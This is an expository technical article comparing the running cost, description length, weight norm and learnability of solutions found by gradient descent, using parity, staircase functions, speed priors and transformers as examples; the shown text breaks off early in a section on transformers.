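# Learnability and execution cost of the solutions that gradient descent finds

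## In what senses can a learned solution be cheap?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of an image or codes for the words of a text, combines them with the weights through successive layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs numbers that represent an answer. The architecture is the fixed plan of that arithmetic, including the number of layers, their widths and the connections between them. Training sets the weights. It usually starts from small random values, runs the network on examples with known answers, and computes a loss, a single number that grows as the answers get worse. Gradient descent then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it fastest, and repeats this many thousands of times. The optimiser is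 the exact rule for each step.

A network with two weights shows how gradient descent can reach different solutions from the same training data. Suppose the network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the only training example is the input (1, 2) with the correct output 5. The loss is then (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)². Starting from the weights (0, 0), every step is along the direction (1, 2), and descent settles at (1, 2), where the loss is zero. But the loss is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, which includes (5, 0), so a run that started at (5, 0) would stay there. On the new input (1, 0), the network outputs 1 with weights (1, 2) and 5 with weights (5, 0).

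More data reduces the number of functions that fit, but rarely to one. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show that if a function has n possible inputs and k possible answers, k^(n−m) functions fit m observations perfectly. In their example, with 19 inputs and 19 answers, the observations are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions (19^16) fit them, divided evenly among the 19 possible values of f(0). Most people would guess f(x) = x, but the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, taken as a remainder after division by 19, fits the three observations just as well and gives f(0) = 9. Whatever makes a training procedure favor one such function over another is called inductive bias.

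The same choice arises in real networks. *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that learned addition with remainders. It first memorized the training pairs. Much later, in a jump known as grokking, it switched to a trigonometric method that also worked on unseen pairs. Both methods fit the training data about equally well, so the fit cannot explain the change. A solution here means a particular way of computing the answers, so two solutions can differ even if they agree on every possible input.

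A natural guess is that training ends up with the cheaper solution. "Cheap" has at least four meanings here, though, and they often disagree.

### Four measures

Execution cost is the resources needed to run a solution once. Complexity theorists measure it on logic circuits, which are networks of gates that each compute something like AND, OR or NOT. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, give the two standard measures, size and depth. Size is the number of gates, which measures total work. Depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how many steps must happen one after another, however much hardware runs in parallel.

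A neural network's computation is usually measured in arithmetic operations. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the common approximations. Running a network with N weights over D tokens (short chunks of text) takes about 2ND operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, and training it on them takes about 6ND. Running a network with a billion weights over a thousand tokens therefore takes about two trillion operations.

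In a standard dense network, the number of operations in a forward pass does not depend on the values of the weights, because the hardware carries out every multiplication, including multiplications by zero. Two solutions in the same architecture therefore require the same number of operations per pass. They can still differ in how many weights and layers the computation really uses or, if a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, in how many tokens it generates. Anyone who claims that training favors fast solutions has to specify which of these measures they mean.

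Description length is the number of bits needed to write a solution down in a fixed code. The ideal version is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program p that makes a universal computer U print an object x:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here |p| is the program's length in bits. A change of programming language changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x, but no algorithm can compute K in general. A more practical relative is the two-part code, which charges for a model H and then for the data D given that model:

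L(D) = min over H of [ L(H) − log₂ P(D | H) ]

The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels using the model's predictions, and it grows when the model is wrong or uncertain. If the model gives each correct label a probability of one half, each label takes 1 bit, while at a probability of 0.99 each takes about 0.015 bits. A longer model is worth having only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds to the model's description.

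For a network, L(H) depends on how the weights are encoded. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, write it as −log₂ α(h), where α is a probability distribution over weight settings that sender and receiver agree on beforehand. Storing every weight at the same precision is one such code, but it usually uses more bits than necessary, since trained networks often compress well. The freedom to choose α is a problem because, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, any probability distribution favors objects that are "simple" under some code, namely the one that gives likely objects short names. The cubic above is shorter than f(x) = x in some languages. The constant in Kolmogorov's theory stops mattering for very long objects, but it can determine which of two small objects counts as simpler.

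Weight norm measures the total size of the weights:

‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

In the two-weight network, the solution (1, 2) has norm 2.24 and the solution (5, 0) has norm 5. Engineers often add weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero during training. The norm depends on the setting of the weights, and many settings may carry out the same solution. For example, many networks use units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying everything that enters such a unit by ten and dividing everything that leaves it by ten changes the norm but not the network's answers. The fair figure for a solution is therefore the smallest norm among the settings that carry it out.

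In one idealised case, that smallest norm tracks description length. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) studies transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly with a growing memory, and whose weights can take only values on a fixed grid with spacing δ. For every computable function f that always returns an answer, the smallest norm (as a sum of p-th powers, in units of δ^p) approaches K(f) / log₂ K(f) as the description length K(f) grows. On a grid, every non-zero weight contributes at least a fixed amount, so the smallest norm is essentially a count of the non-zero weights, and recording the position of each one takes a roughly logarithmic number of bits. The theorem concerns the best weights that exist, and doesn't establish whether gradient descent gets near them. It also doesn't cover ordinary transformers, which don't loop.

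Learnability is the number of examples and gradient steps that a given training procedure needs to reach a solution from its usual starting point. Goldberg and colleagues set out learning theory's standard way to count examples, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. It measures how many examples a learner needs so that, with probability at least 1 − δ (here δ is the tolerated chance of failure), the rule it outputs errs on at most a fraction ε of fresh inputs.

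For gradient steps, Poli and Yilmaz (2026), in *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy*, adapt a measure that John Koza devised for programs that evolve by selection. Suppose a fraction P(i) of runs, each from a fresh random start, reaches the target accuracy within i steps. The number of runs that gives a 99% chance of at least one success is then

R(i) = log(0.01) / log(1 − P(i))

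and the effort is i × R(i), at whichever stopping point i makes it smallest. If half of all runs succeed within 1,000 steps, that stopping point costs about 6,600 steps. If one run in a hundred does, it costs about 458,000. If none ever does, the effort is infinite, even where the average accuracy looks respectable.

Poli and Yilmaz stress that the figure depends on the model. It also depends on the optimiser, the step size and the distribution of starting points, and no theorem like Kolmogorov's bounds the difference these choices make by a constant. Both counts also end once the network reaches a set accuracy. Two runs that reach 99% may have found different solutions, and the only way to tell is to examine the networks or test them on well-chosen inputs.

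### Multiplication by table and by procedure

One solution to the task of multiplying two 8-bit numbers (whole numbers from 0 to 255) is a table of all the products. There are 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible pairs, and every product fits in 16 bits, so the table occupies 65,536 × 16 = 1,048,576 bits. Running it takes a single lookup.

The other solution is the schoolbook method in binary. It goes through the eight bits of the second number and, for each 1, adds a copy of the first number, shifted left to match the bit's position, to a running total. For 13 × 11, the number 11 is 1011 in binary, so the method adds 13, 26 and 104 to get 143. A few lines of code, perhaps a thousand bits in a compact language, describe the method. Running it takes eight tests and up to eight additions.

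The table is over a million bits long but quick to use, while the procedure is short but slower. Both give the same output on every input. The function they compute has low Kolmogorov complexity whichever one is used, because Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes the function. The million bits are the length of the table written out in full.

The table's speed also depends on a memory that can fetch any entry in one step. In a circuit built from gates, the schoolbook method has the advantage. It needs roughly 320 gates, while a straightforward circuit for the table needs a tree of some 65,000 selectors for each of the 16 output bits, or about a million in all before any simplification. Goldberg and colleagues describe a small circuit as a compressed form of the full table of answers. The schoolbook circuit is an example, since a function built from few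 gates can be described briefly by listing the gates and their connections. Such functions are rare. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost all functions of n bits with a one-bit answer need on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates.

A solution with a short description can still take a long time to run. One example is a program that scrambles a 64-bit number by applying the same short rule a million times. Writing "a million" takes about 20 bits, so the whole description is hardly longer than the rule. Running the program takes a million sequential steps unless someone finds a shortcut, and for many such rules nobody knows one. Adding ten bits to the description is enough to raise the number of steps to a billion.

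The counts of bits, gates and lookups don't involve a training procedure, so they don't measure learnability. A network could learn the multiplication table one pair at a time, but it would have to see all 65,536 pairs. It might find the schoolbook method from far fewer, or it might never find it. Parity is the standard example of a function that takes very few gates to compute but can be very hard for gradient descent to learn. Its output depends on whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even.

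### Where the question about running cost comes from

Artificial intelligence inherited from economics and philosophy an ideal of the perfectly rational agent, which always takes the best action and pays nothing for working out what it is. No real machine can do this. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper of 1995, use tournament chess as an illustration. A program that searches every line to the end would choose perfect moves, and it would lose on time. They propose to look for the best program instead of the best action. Given a machine M, the set of programs that M can run, and a set of environments E, a bounded-optimal agent runs the program

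l* = argmax over programs l on M of V(l, M, E)

where V is the value of what happens when M actually executes l, delays included.

In their simplest setting, an agent chooses among decision procedures, each with a quality q and a running time t. With a known deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. With a fixed penalty c per second, it is the procedure with the largest q − ct. These two rules can select different procedures. For example, three procedures from the same paper have qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The middle one is best under a deadline of 6 seconds, but no penalty per second makes it the only best choice. The slowest is best when c is below 0.1, the fastest is best when c is above 0.1, and all three tie when c is exactly 0.1.

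A second line of thought comes from the theory of description length. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time altogether, and *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) gives the obvious complaint, a very short program that runs for a million years before it answers. Leonid Levin's remedy adds the logarithm of the running time t(p, x) to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = min over p of { |p| + log₂ t(p, x) }

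Unlike K, this quantity is computable. It also penalizes slow programs only lightly. A program that runs for a million years at a billion steps per second takes about 3 × 10²² steps, and the logarithm of that number is about 75 bits, less than ten characters of program text.

Jürgen Schmidhuber turned the idea into a rule for weighing hypotheses, the speed prior, which *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) presented as a new measure of simplicity. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) starts from the postulate that all the data no method can compute within time t should together have a probability at most proportional to 1/t. It then defines the speed prior using a machine that tosses a coin to choose each new bit of its program and halves its time allowance with each bit. Whenever the allowance runs out, the machine tosses again, doubling the allowance on heads and stopping permanently on tails.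 The prior probability of x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that, up to a constant factor, this amounts to

S(x) = sum over programs p that print x of 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x)

The formula follows from the coin tosses. Each extra program bit halves the program's weight twice, once because the coin has to come up right and once because the bit halves the time allowance, which takes an extra head to restore. Each doubling of the running time halves the weight once. So in the original speed prior, one extra bit of length lowers the weight as much as a fourfold increase in running time. Filan and colleagues also define a variant with 2^(−|p|) in place of 2^(−2|p|), which follows Levin's measure directly, so one extra bit lowers the weight as much as one doubling of the running time.

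The name "speed prior" is therefore a little misleading. If the multiplication procedure takes 1,000 bits and 100 steps, its complexity on Levin's scale is about 1,007, compared with more than a million for the table. Both forms of the speed prior assign astronomically more probability to the slower solution. Safety arguments that appeal to a speed prior inherit this property unless they define the term differently.

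Levin's measure is directly linked to learnability for a search called FAST, which runs all programs side by side and gives the shorter ones more time. According to *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, FAST prints x after a number of steps proportional to 2^Kt(x). So length and running time together determine how hard a solution is for FAST to find, and finding a 1,000-bit program would take impossibly long. Gradient descent doesn't enumerate programs, so the formula doesn't apply to it.

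### Four ways a resource can shape the result

If a trained network holds a solution that is cheap in one of these senses, there could be several reasons, and they lead to different predictions about what happens when the training changes.

The resource may have a *hard limit*. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a computation that needs more sequential steps than the layers supply won't fit into a single pass. A computation that does fit gains nothing by using fewer steps. Limits can still have large effects. Finzi and colleagues consider only programs that run within a time bound, and look for the one that minimises a two-part code. They apply this to a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string. Without the bound, a model could work out the seed, and the code would only need to be about as long as the seed. They prove that if the model is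 confined to polynomial time, the code must be nearly as long as the string.

A cost may be a *penalty*, a term in the training objective that training balances against error. Weight decay, for example, penalizes the norm of the weights. The usual loss has no penalty for execution cost because it measures only the error in the answer, not the computation used to produce it. An engineer can add one, such as a penalty for each generated token. Doubling a penalty should change the result even when no resource limit is close to being reached.

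Gradient descent may have a *bias among equally good solutions*, even with no limit in force and no term in the objective that favors one of them. In the two-weight network, for example, the loss has no norm term, yet descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2), the point of smallest norm on the line of perfect fits. Descent from (5, 0) does not end there. Such a bias comes from the procedure together with its starting point, and changing either can remove it.

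Finally, gradient steps from the usual starting point may not lead to a better solution, even when the architecture can represent it and the objective would reward it. The difficulty is then in training, however much compute the solution would need to run. Shaw and colleagues give a clear example. They set the weights by hand for an algorithmic task, which showed that the architecture could represent a solution that had a short description and worked well on new inputs. Their description-length objective favoured this solution, but standard optimisers that minimised the same objective from random weights failed to find such a solution.

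## Can a solution be cheap to run and still be out of gradient descent's reach?

The hand-built solution that Shaw and colleagues' optimizers missed was a single experimental case, and a different optimizer might have found it. Parity allows a stronger claim, because mathematicians have proved that a whole family of training methods fails on it. The task has n input bits, of which k matter. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those k bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees random inputs with their correct answers and must work out which bits matter.

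Running the solution takes very little computation. An XOR gate outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ, so a chain of k − 1 gates computes the parity of k bits. Ten relevant bits need nine gates, and arranging them in a tree reduces the depth to four. The solution also has a short description. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten input bits out of a hundred, so 44 bits are enough to record the choice. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so a learner with unlimited computing time could usually identify the subset from about fifty examples.

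The number of steps that gradient descent needs is another matter.

### Why the gradient looks the same for every subset

The reason is easier to see with the bits written as +1 and −1, where −1 stands for a one. The parity of a subset S is then a product:

χ_S(x) = product of x_i over all i in S

If you multiply two different parities together, the bits they share cancel, since x_i² = 1, leaving the parity of the bits that belong to only one of the two subsets. That parity equals +1 on exactly half of all inputs, so any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. A learner that guesses nine of the ten relevant bits correctly therefore scores 50%, the same as one that guesses none.

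Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this into a bound on the gradient. Suppose a network computes p(x), and the loss is half the squared error against the target h. The slope of the average loss with respect to one weight is

E[ p(x) g(x) ] − E[ h(x) g(x) ]

where E is the average over all inputs and g(x) is the rate at which the network's output changes with that weight. The first term is the same for every target. Only the second depends on which subset is right. It is the correlation between the right parity and g, and g depends only on the current weights.

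Since the candidate parities are uncorrelated with one another, they behave like perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to at most the average of g². So g can line up well with a few candidates, but its correlation with a typical one out of 1.7 × 10¹³ has to be tiny. Adding this up over all the weights gives the theorem:

Var ≤ G² / N

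Here N is the number of candidates, and G² bounds the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output. Var is the average squared distance between the gradient for one target and the mean gradient over all targets. For ten bits out of a hundred, √N is about 4.2 million, so the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically at most a four-millionth of G. The sampling error in a batch of b examples is roughly G/√b, so the batch would need about 10¹³ examples to make the error that small.

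The bound holds for any architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't get around it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained a network to compute the parity of a subset of the input bits, drawn at random from all 2ⁿ subsets. The network had one hidden layer with ten times as many units as input bits, more than enough to represent any parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew. At around 30 bits, the network was still at chance after any reasonable training time.

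An older theorem covers more than gradients. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) considers a learner that never sees an individual example. The learner submits a yes-or-no property of a labeled example, such as "the first bit equals the label", and a tolerance τ, and receives the probability that the property holds, to within τ. An efficient learner must keep the number of queries, the time to check each property, and 1/τ below some fixed power of n. The average gradient fits this format because each component is an average of something computed from one example at a time.

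Kearns proved that no efficient learner of this kind exists for the class of all parities on n bits, even when the inputs are uniformly random. For any property the learner asks about, the true probability has a variance of at most 1/2ⁿ⁺² across all the parities. For n = 100 that is a standard deviation of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, far below any tolerance the learner may ask for. So the learner could receive the average over all parities as the answer to each query, whichever parity was the target. After all its queries nearly every parity would still be possible, and no guess can be close to many parities because any two of them disagree on half of the inputs. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about computational hardness.

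That class contains subsets of every size. If the subset size is fixed at k, there are only about n^k subsets, and a learner can try them all in polynomial time, though the exponent grows with k. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the lower bound by counting the candidates each query can test, which is only about 1/τ² for a query with tolerance τ. With a tolerance of 0.001, that is a million candidates per query, so finding ten bits out of a hundred would take roughly 17 million queries.

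### Networks that learned small parities

Ordinary training can learn small parities. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 bits out of n = 10, 20 or 30. They tested two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units, others with only k hidden units (the fewest that can represent the parity), single neurons with wave-shaped responses, small transformers, and networks that multiply k weighted sums together. The transformers and the two-layer networks with only k units needed larger batches, but every other architecture worked with every batch size from 1 to 1,024. An architecture counted as working at a given batch size if at least a fifth of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps for at least one of four step sizes. The number of steps grew roughly as n^O(k) (n to a power proportional to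 k), which is close to the statistical-query limit.

In most runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues found several reasons to reject the explanation that the weights wandered at random until they hit the right subset. The luckiest runs of a random search finish almost at once, but none of their million runs did. Runs from the same initial weights took similar times even when they saw different examples. Widening the network also didn't speed up training the way extra random guesses would.

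Their alternative starts from the first gradient. A single neuron with all its weights equal to 1 outputs the sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The gradient for the weight on x_i contains the average of χ_S(x) · x_i over the inputs where the sum is positive. This product has k − 1 bits if x_i is relevant, because x_i cancels a factor, and k + 1 bits if it is irrelevant. The shorter product correlates slightly more strongly with whether the sum is positive, by an amount of order n^(−(k−1)/2). The gradient therefore differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant weights, and repeated steps can amplify the difference. They could track this during the plateau, when the error curve showed no progress, by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values.

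They proved a version of this for two-layer networks with about 2^k hidden units and batches of about n^k examples. With batches that large, the relevant bits can be distinguished from the others after a single step, so the computation goes into processing many examples instead of taking many steps.

These experiments don't contradict the lower bounds. The largest case in the grid, four bits out of 30, has 27,405 candidate subsets, compared with 1.7 × 10¹³ for ten out of a hundred. The measured exponent also got worse for larger n, so even extrapolating the n^O(k) pattern may be too optimistic.

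### A costlier function that is easier to learn

A small change to the target removes most of the difficulty. Instead of the parity alone, take the sum

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_k

which theorists call a staircase. The last term is the parity of all k bits. The function gives a number instead of a yes or no, and the learner still has to find out which of the n inputs play the roles of x₁ to x_k. Computing it takes a running product, plus an addition for each term after the first. Writing it down takes more bits than parity does, because the order of the variables now matters.

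| For ten variables out of n = 100 | Parity | Staircase |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications and additions | 9 | 18 |
| Bits needed to record the variables | 44 | 66 |
| New variables in the largest jump | 10 | 1 |
| Predicted growth in training steps | n⁹ | n |

The staircase takes more computation to run and is longer to describe, but it is far easier to learn. Its first term correlates with x₁, so the gradient quickly raises the weights on x₁. The second term, x₁x₂, contributes to the gradient for the weight on x₂ through the average of x₁x₂ · x₂, which equals x₁, multiplied by the neuron's sensitivity to its input. This average is zero as long as the neuron's output does not depend on x₁. Once it does, the sensitivity varies with x₁, the average is no longer zero, and the weight on x₂ starts to grow. The same then happens with x₃.

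Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, worked out which functions get this help. Any function of ±1 inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products of those inputs. The function has the merged-staircase property if those products can be ordered so that each contains at most one variable that hasn't appeared in an earlier product. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has the property because all four variables appear on their own before the final product. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ doesn't have it, because x₃ and x₄ appear only in the product x₃x₄, which adds two new variables at once.

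Their theorem concerns wide two-layer networks trained on each example once, on targets that depend on a fixed number of bits while n grows. With a number of examples proportional to n, these networks can learn targets that have the property, for almost every choice of coefficients, while the error on targets without it stays above some fixed level. One target that has the property but can't be learned this way is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. Swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves this function unchanged, and in the idealized training dynamics each neuron's weights on x₁ and x₂ stay equal, as do those on x₃ and x₄. The network therefore can't learn that x₃ multiplies x₁ and not x₂. Almost any change to the coefficients removes this symmetry. Plain staircases have no such exceptions, provided the neurons' response curve is smooth and meets a mild condition at zero.

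Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, then studied functions in which a product can add several new variables at once. They defined the leap L of a function as the largest number of new variables that any one product adds, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. A staircase has leap 1, and a parity of k bits has leap k. They conjectured that, up to logarithmic factors, training takes about n^(L−1) steps when L is at least 2, and about n steps when L is 1. They proved a version of this for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs, using a modified update rule and training the layers one after the other.

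Adding a term can therefore make a function easier to learn. The product x₁⋯x₁₀ has leap 10. Adding x₁⋯x₅ to it lowers the leap to 5, and the predicted number of steps drops from about n⁹ to about n⁴. In an experiment with n = 100, Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 hidden units on a sum of four products, with 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, where each product contained the one before. The network learned the products in that order, with a plateau before each drop in the error. During such a plateau, the network's weights stay near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero although some direction still leads downhill. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how to describe such stages exactly in the nonlinear networks used in practice.

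Extra labels can help in the same way as extra terms. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network to predict the parity of the slopes in k small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down. When trained on the parity alone, the network stopped making progress as k grew, even with 20,000 steps. When training also used the correct slope for each image, 2,500 steps were enough for a large advantage.

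The two-layer theorems leave open what depth adds. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) studies functions in which each long product combines a fixed number of shorter ones. Its main example for 1,024 inputs starts with 512 products of two variables each, multiplies them in pairs to get 256 products of four, and continues until one product contains all 1,024 variables. The target is a weighted sum of all 1,023 products.

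A network whose depth grows with the logarithm of n learns these functions in polynomial time, because each layer only has to multiply products that the previous layer found. Networks of any fixed depth with smooth response curves and weights of limited size can't even approximate the example well when n is large. Training can therefore find a solution that needs more layers as n grows, but the procedure differs from ordinary gradient descent on the whole network. It trains one layer at a time and one weight at a time, sets small weights to zero, and uses layers with the right kind of multiplication built in. Ren and colleagues leave training the whole network at once as an open problem.

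### What stops gradient descent on the way

Lower bounds show that training fails, but not where it gets stuck. The traditional explanation is that it gets stuck in a bad local minimum, where every small change to the weights raises the loss although a much better solution exists elsewhere. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) describes a type of model in which bad local minima are largely not the cause.

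In their model, the tree tensor network, each node of a tree takes a short list of numbers from each of its children and multiplies the entries in every combination. It then sums the products, weighted by a trainable table of coefficients, into a new list for its parent. A node with a suitable table acts as a logic gate, so the tree can represent any formula in which each input appears once. The parity of n bits needs n − 1 nodes with eight coefficients each. Evaluation takes one pass up the tree, and the weight norm of this solution is only 2√(n − 1), or about 16 for 64 bits. Because these networks can represent every parity, Kearns's theorem applies to them as it does to ordinary networks.

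Simpler models can't show this gap between running and learning. Deep linear networks, which theorists often study because the mathematics is tractable, represent only linear functions, and none of those are hard to learn. Kernel methods fail for a different reason. They predict by comparing a new input x with stored training inputs x_i:

f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + a₂k(x, x₂) + … + a_m k(x, x_m)

Here k is a fixed measure of similarity, and training only sets the coefficients a_i. A single prediction takes m comparisons, one for each stored example, and fitting the coefficients takes a number of operations that is a modest power of m. So if running the result is feasible, learning it is feasible too. Furman and colleagues conclude that no kernel method can contain a function that takes little compute to run but is hard to learn. Their conclusion covers the popular approximation that treats a very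 wide neural network as a kernel.

For tree tensor networks they prove that every local minimum is a global one, provided its weights have the smallest norm among all settings that compute the same function. The theorem assumes squared error, a tree-shaped network and a target that the network can represent exactly. The norm condition is less restrictive than it looks, because training in very small steps preserves it and weight decay draws other starting points towards it. Even without the condition, every imperfect setting has a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. They used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to verify this theorem on minima and a second one on where saddles can occur.

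What remains is saddles. Consider parity on all n bits, with every coefficient in the network set to one half. The network then gives both possible answers a score of one half, whatever the input. The gradient is zero there, and Furman and colleagues prove that within a small distance r of this point the loss can fall by at most

C · r^(n/2 + 1)

for some constant C that may depend on n. An ordinary saddle lets the loss fall in proportion to r². With 64 bits the exponent here is 33, so a move of 0.1 lowers the loss by at most C × 10⁻³³. The flatness has the same origin as the missing signal in the gradient. A guess that ignores even one bit has no correlation with the full parity. All n/2 nodes at the bottom of the tree therefore have to change before the output improves at all, and the improvement is a product of that many small changes.

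The loss can therefore be lowered from this saddle, but the gradient gives very little signal about which direction lowers it. The result does not show that training from ordinary random weights passes close to this saddle, or how long it would stay there. The claim that hard targets in general produce flat saddles is a conjecture.

### Learners that get past parity

Kearns's theorem is about a class of targets. A single parity that the designer knows in advance isn't hard, since the designer can set the right weights at the start. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make this point about the parity of all the input bits, which a suitable recurrent network (one that reads its input bit by bit) learns. The hardness also depends on the inputs being uniformly random, and several teams have shown that networks learn parities efficiently when the inputs follow a more helpful distribution.

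The largest exception is an old and simple algorithm. Write c_i = 1 if bit i belongs to the subset and c_i = 0 if it doesn't. With the bits as zeros and ones again, each example gives a linear equation in these unknowns, with sums taken as remainders after division by 2. For three bits, suppose the examples are 110 with answer 1, 011 with answer 1, and 111 with answer 0:

c₁ + c₂ = 1
c₂ + c₃ = 1
c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0

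Subtracting the first equation from the third gives c₃ = 1. Then c₂ = 0 and c₁ = 1, so the relevant bits are the first and the third. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for such systems, needs only slightly more than n random examples and about n³ operations, whether the subset has ten bits or fifty. For n = 100, that is around a million operations, which a laptop finishes in well under a second.

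Elimination succeeds because it uses each example exactly, while a statistical query returns only an approximate average over all of them. This also makes elimination fragile, since one wrong label can ruin the whole calculation. If a fixed fraction of labels are wrong at random, nobody knows a polynomial-time method for parities in general. The best-known algorithm, from Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2000), takes slightly less than exponential time. Despite the noise, it can learn parities confined to the first few bits (about log n · log log n of them) in polynomial time, which no efficient statistical-query learner can do. Theorists believe that any method for learning noisy parity on k unknown bits takes time that grows at least as fast as n to some power proportional to k, and Barak and colleagues point out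 that several encryption schemes depend on that belief.

Gradient descent can also get around the theorem's limit, at least in principle. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that it learns parities in polynomial time with small enough batches and carefully chosen starting weights that don't depend on the target parity. The network is in effect a computer, and the gradient steps feed it examples and run a different learning algorithm on them.

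Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, found roughly how the power of gradient descent depends on the batch size b and the rounding error ρ in the gradient. If bρ is below 1/8, the gradient is precise enough to reveal individual examples, and training a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², gradient descent is no more powerful than statistical queries. With a rounding error of about a thousandth, the first case covers batches of up to roughly a hundred examples, and the second covers batches of many millions.

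Kearns's theorem alone doesn't explain why ordinary networks fail on parity in experiments, since real training often uses small batches and fairly precise arithmetic. The explanation has to involve ordinary architectures and starting points. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) supplies part of it by analyzing plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses one fresh example per step, with no artificial noise. When the average gradient is very weak, the random variation between examples dominates, and the first-layer weights drift much like a random walk. In d dimensions, a random direction has a correlation of only about 1/√d with any particular useful direction, so the weights stay poorly aligned for a very long time.

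Barzilai and Shamir prove that plain training of two-layer networks can't learn certain wave-like functions, which extend parity to continuous inputs, in a polynomial number of steps. The proof assumes that rare, extreme gradients don't dominate the updates. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) extends the statistical-query bounds to the network itself by counting how many neurons with distinct responses a learner needs at the start. For sparse parity, that number grows with the number of candidate subsets unless the learner has finer precision or more time.

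Learnability therefore depends on both the target and the learner. Parity on unknown bits is hard to learn with gradient descent on ordinary networks but easy to learn with Gaussian elimination, even though the same nine gates compute it in both cases.

Some classes of functions probably can't be learned by any efficient learner. A pseudorandom function is a fast procedure with a short secret key built in. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses, even if the test can choose the inputs. A learner that could predict the output on a new input better than chance would be such a test, so no efficient learner can exist. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but practically all modern cryptography relies on that assumption. Abbe and colleagues conclude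 that, under the same assumption, networks of moderate size can represent functions that no polynomial-time training procedure can learn. Once the general procedure is known, a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key takes 128 bits to specify, and a computer can evaluate it in microseconds.

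## Why do transformers miss algorithms that their weights could hold?

A transformer turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention gives each position a weighted average of the vectors at the positions it can access, with weights that sum to 1. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately, and layer normalization keeps the vectors at a steady scale. After the last layer, an output layer turns the final vector into a score for each possible answer.

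A transformer can express a function if some setting of its weights computes it, which researchers usually prove by constructing such a setting by hand. The function is learnable only if training reaches one. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs weights that compute the parity of an entire input string, yet several teams have trained transformers on this task without success. The statistical-query theorem doesn't explain this failure, because the difficulty it describes comes from not knowing which bits matter, and in this task all of them do. Researchers have therefore looked at how transformers start out, what error signal reaches their layers, and the order in which the layers learn.

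### Starting weights that ignore single bits

The sensitivity of a function at a given input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. Parity has sensitivity N at every string of N bits. The function FIRST, which returns the first bit, has sensitivity 1 everywhere. For majority on 101 bits, a single flip can change the output only if the string has exactly 50 or 51 ones, so about 84% of strings have sensitivity 0.

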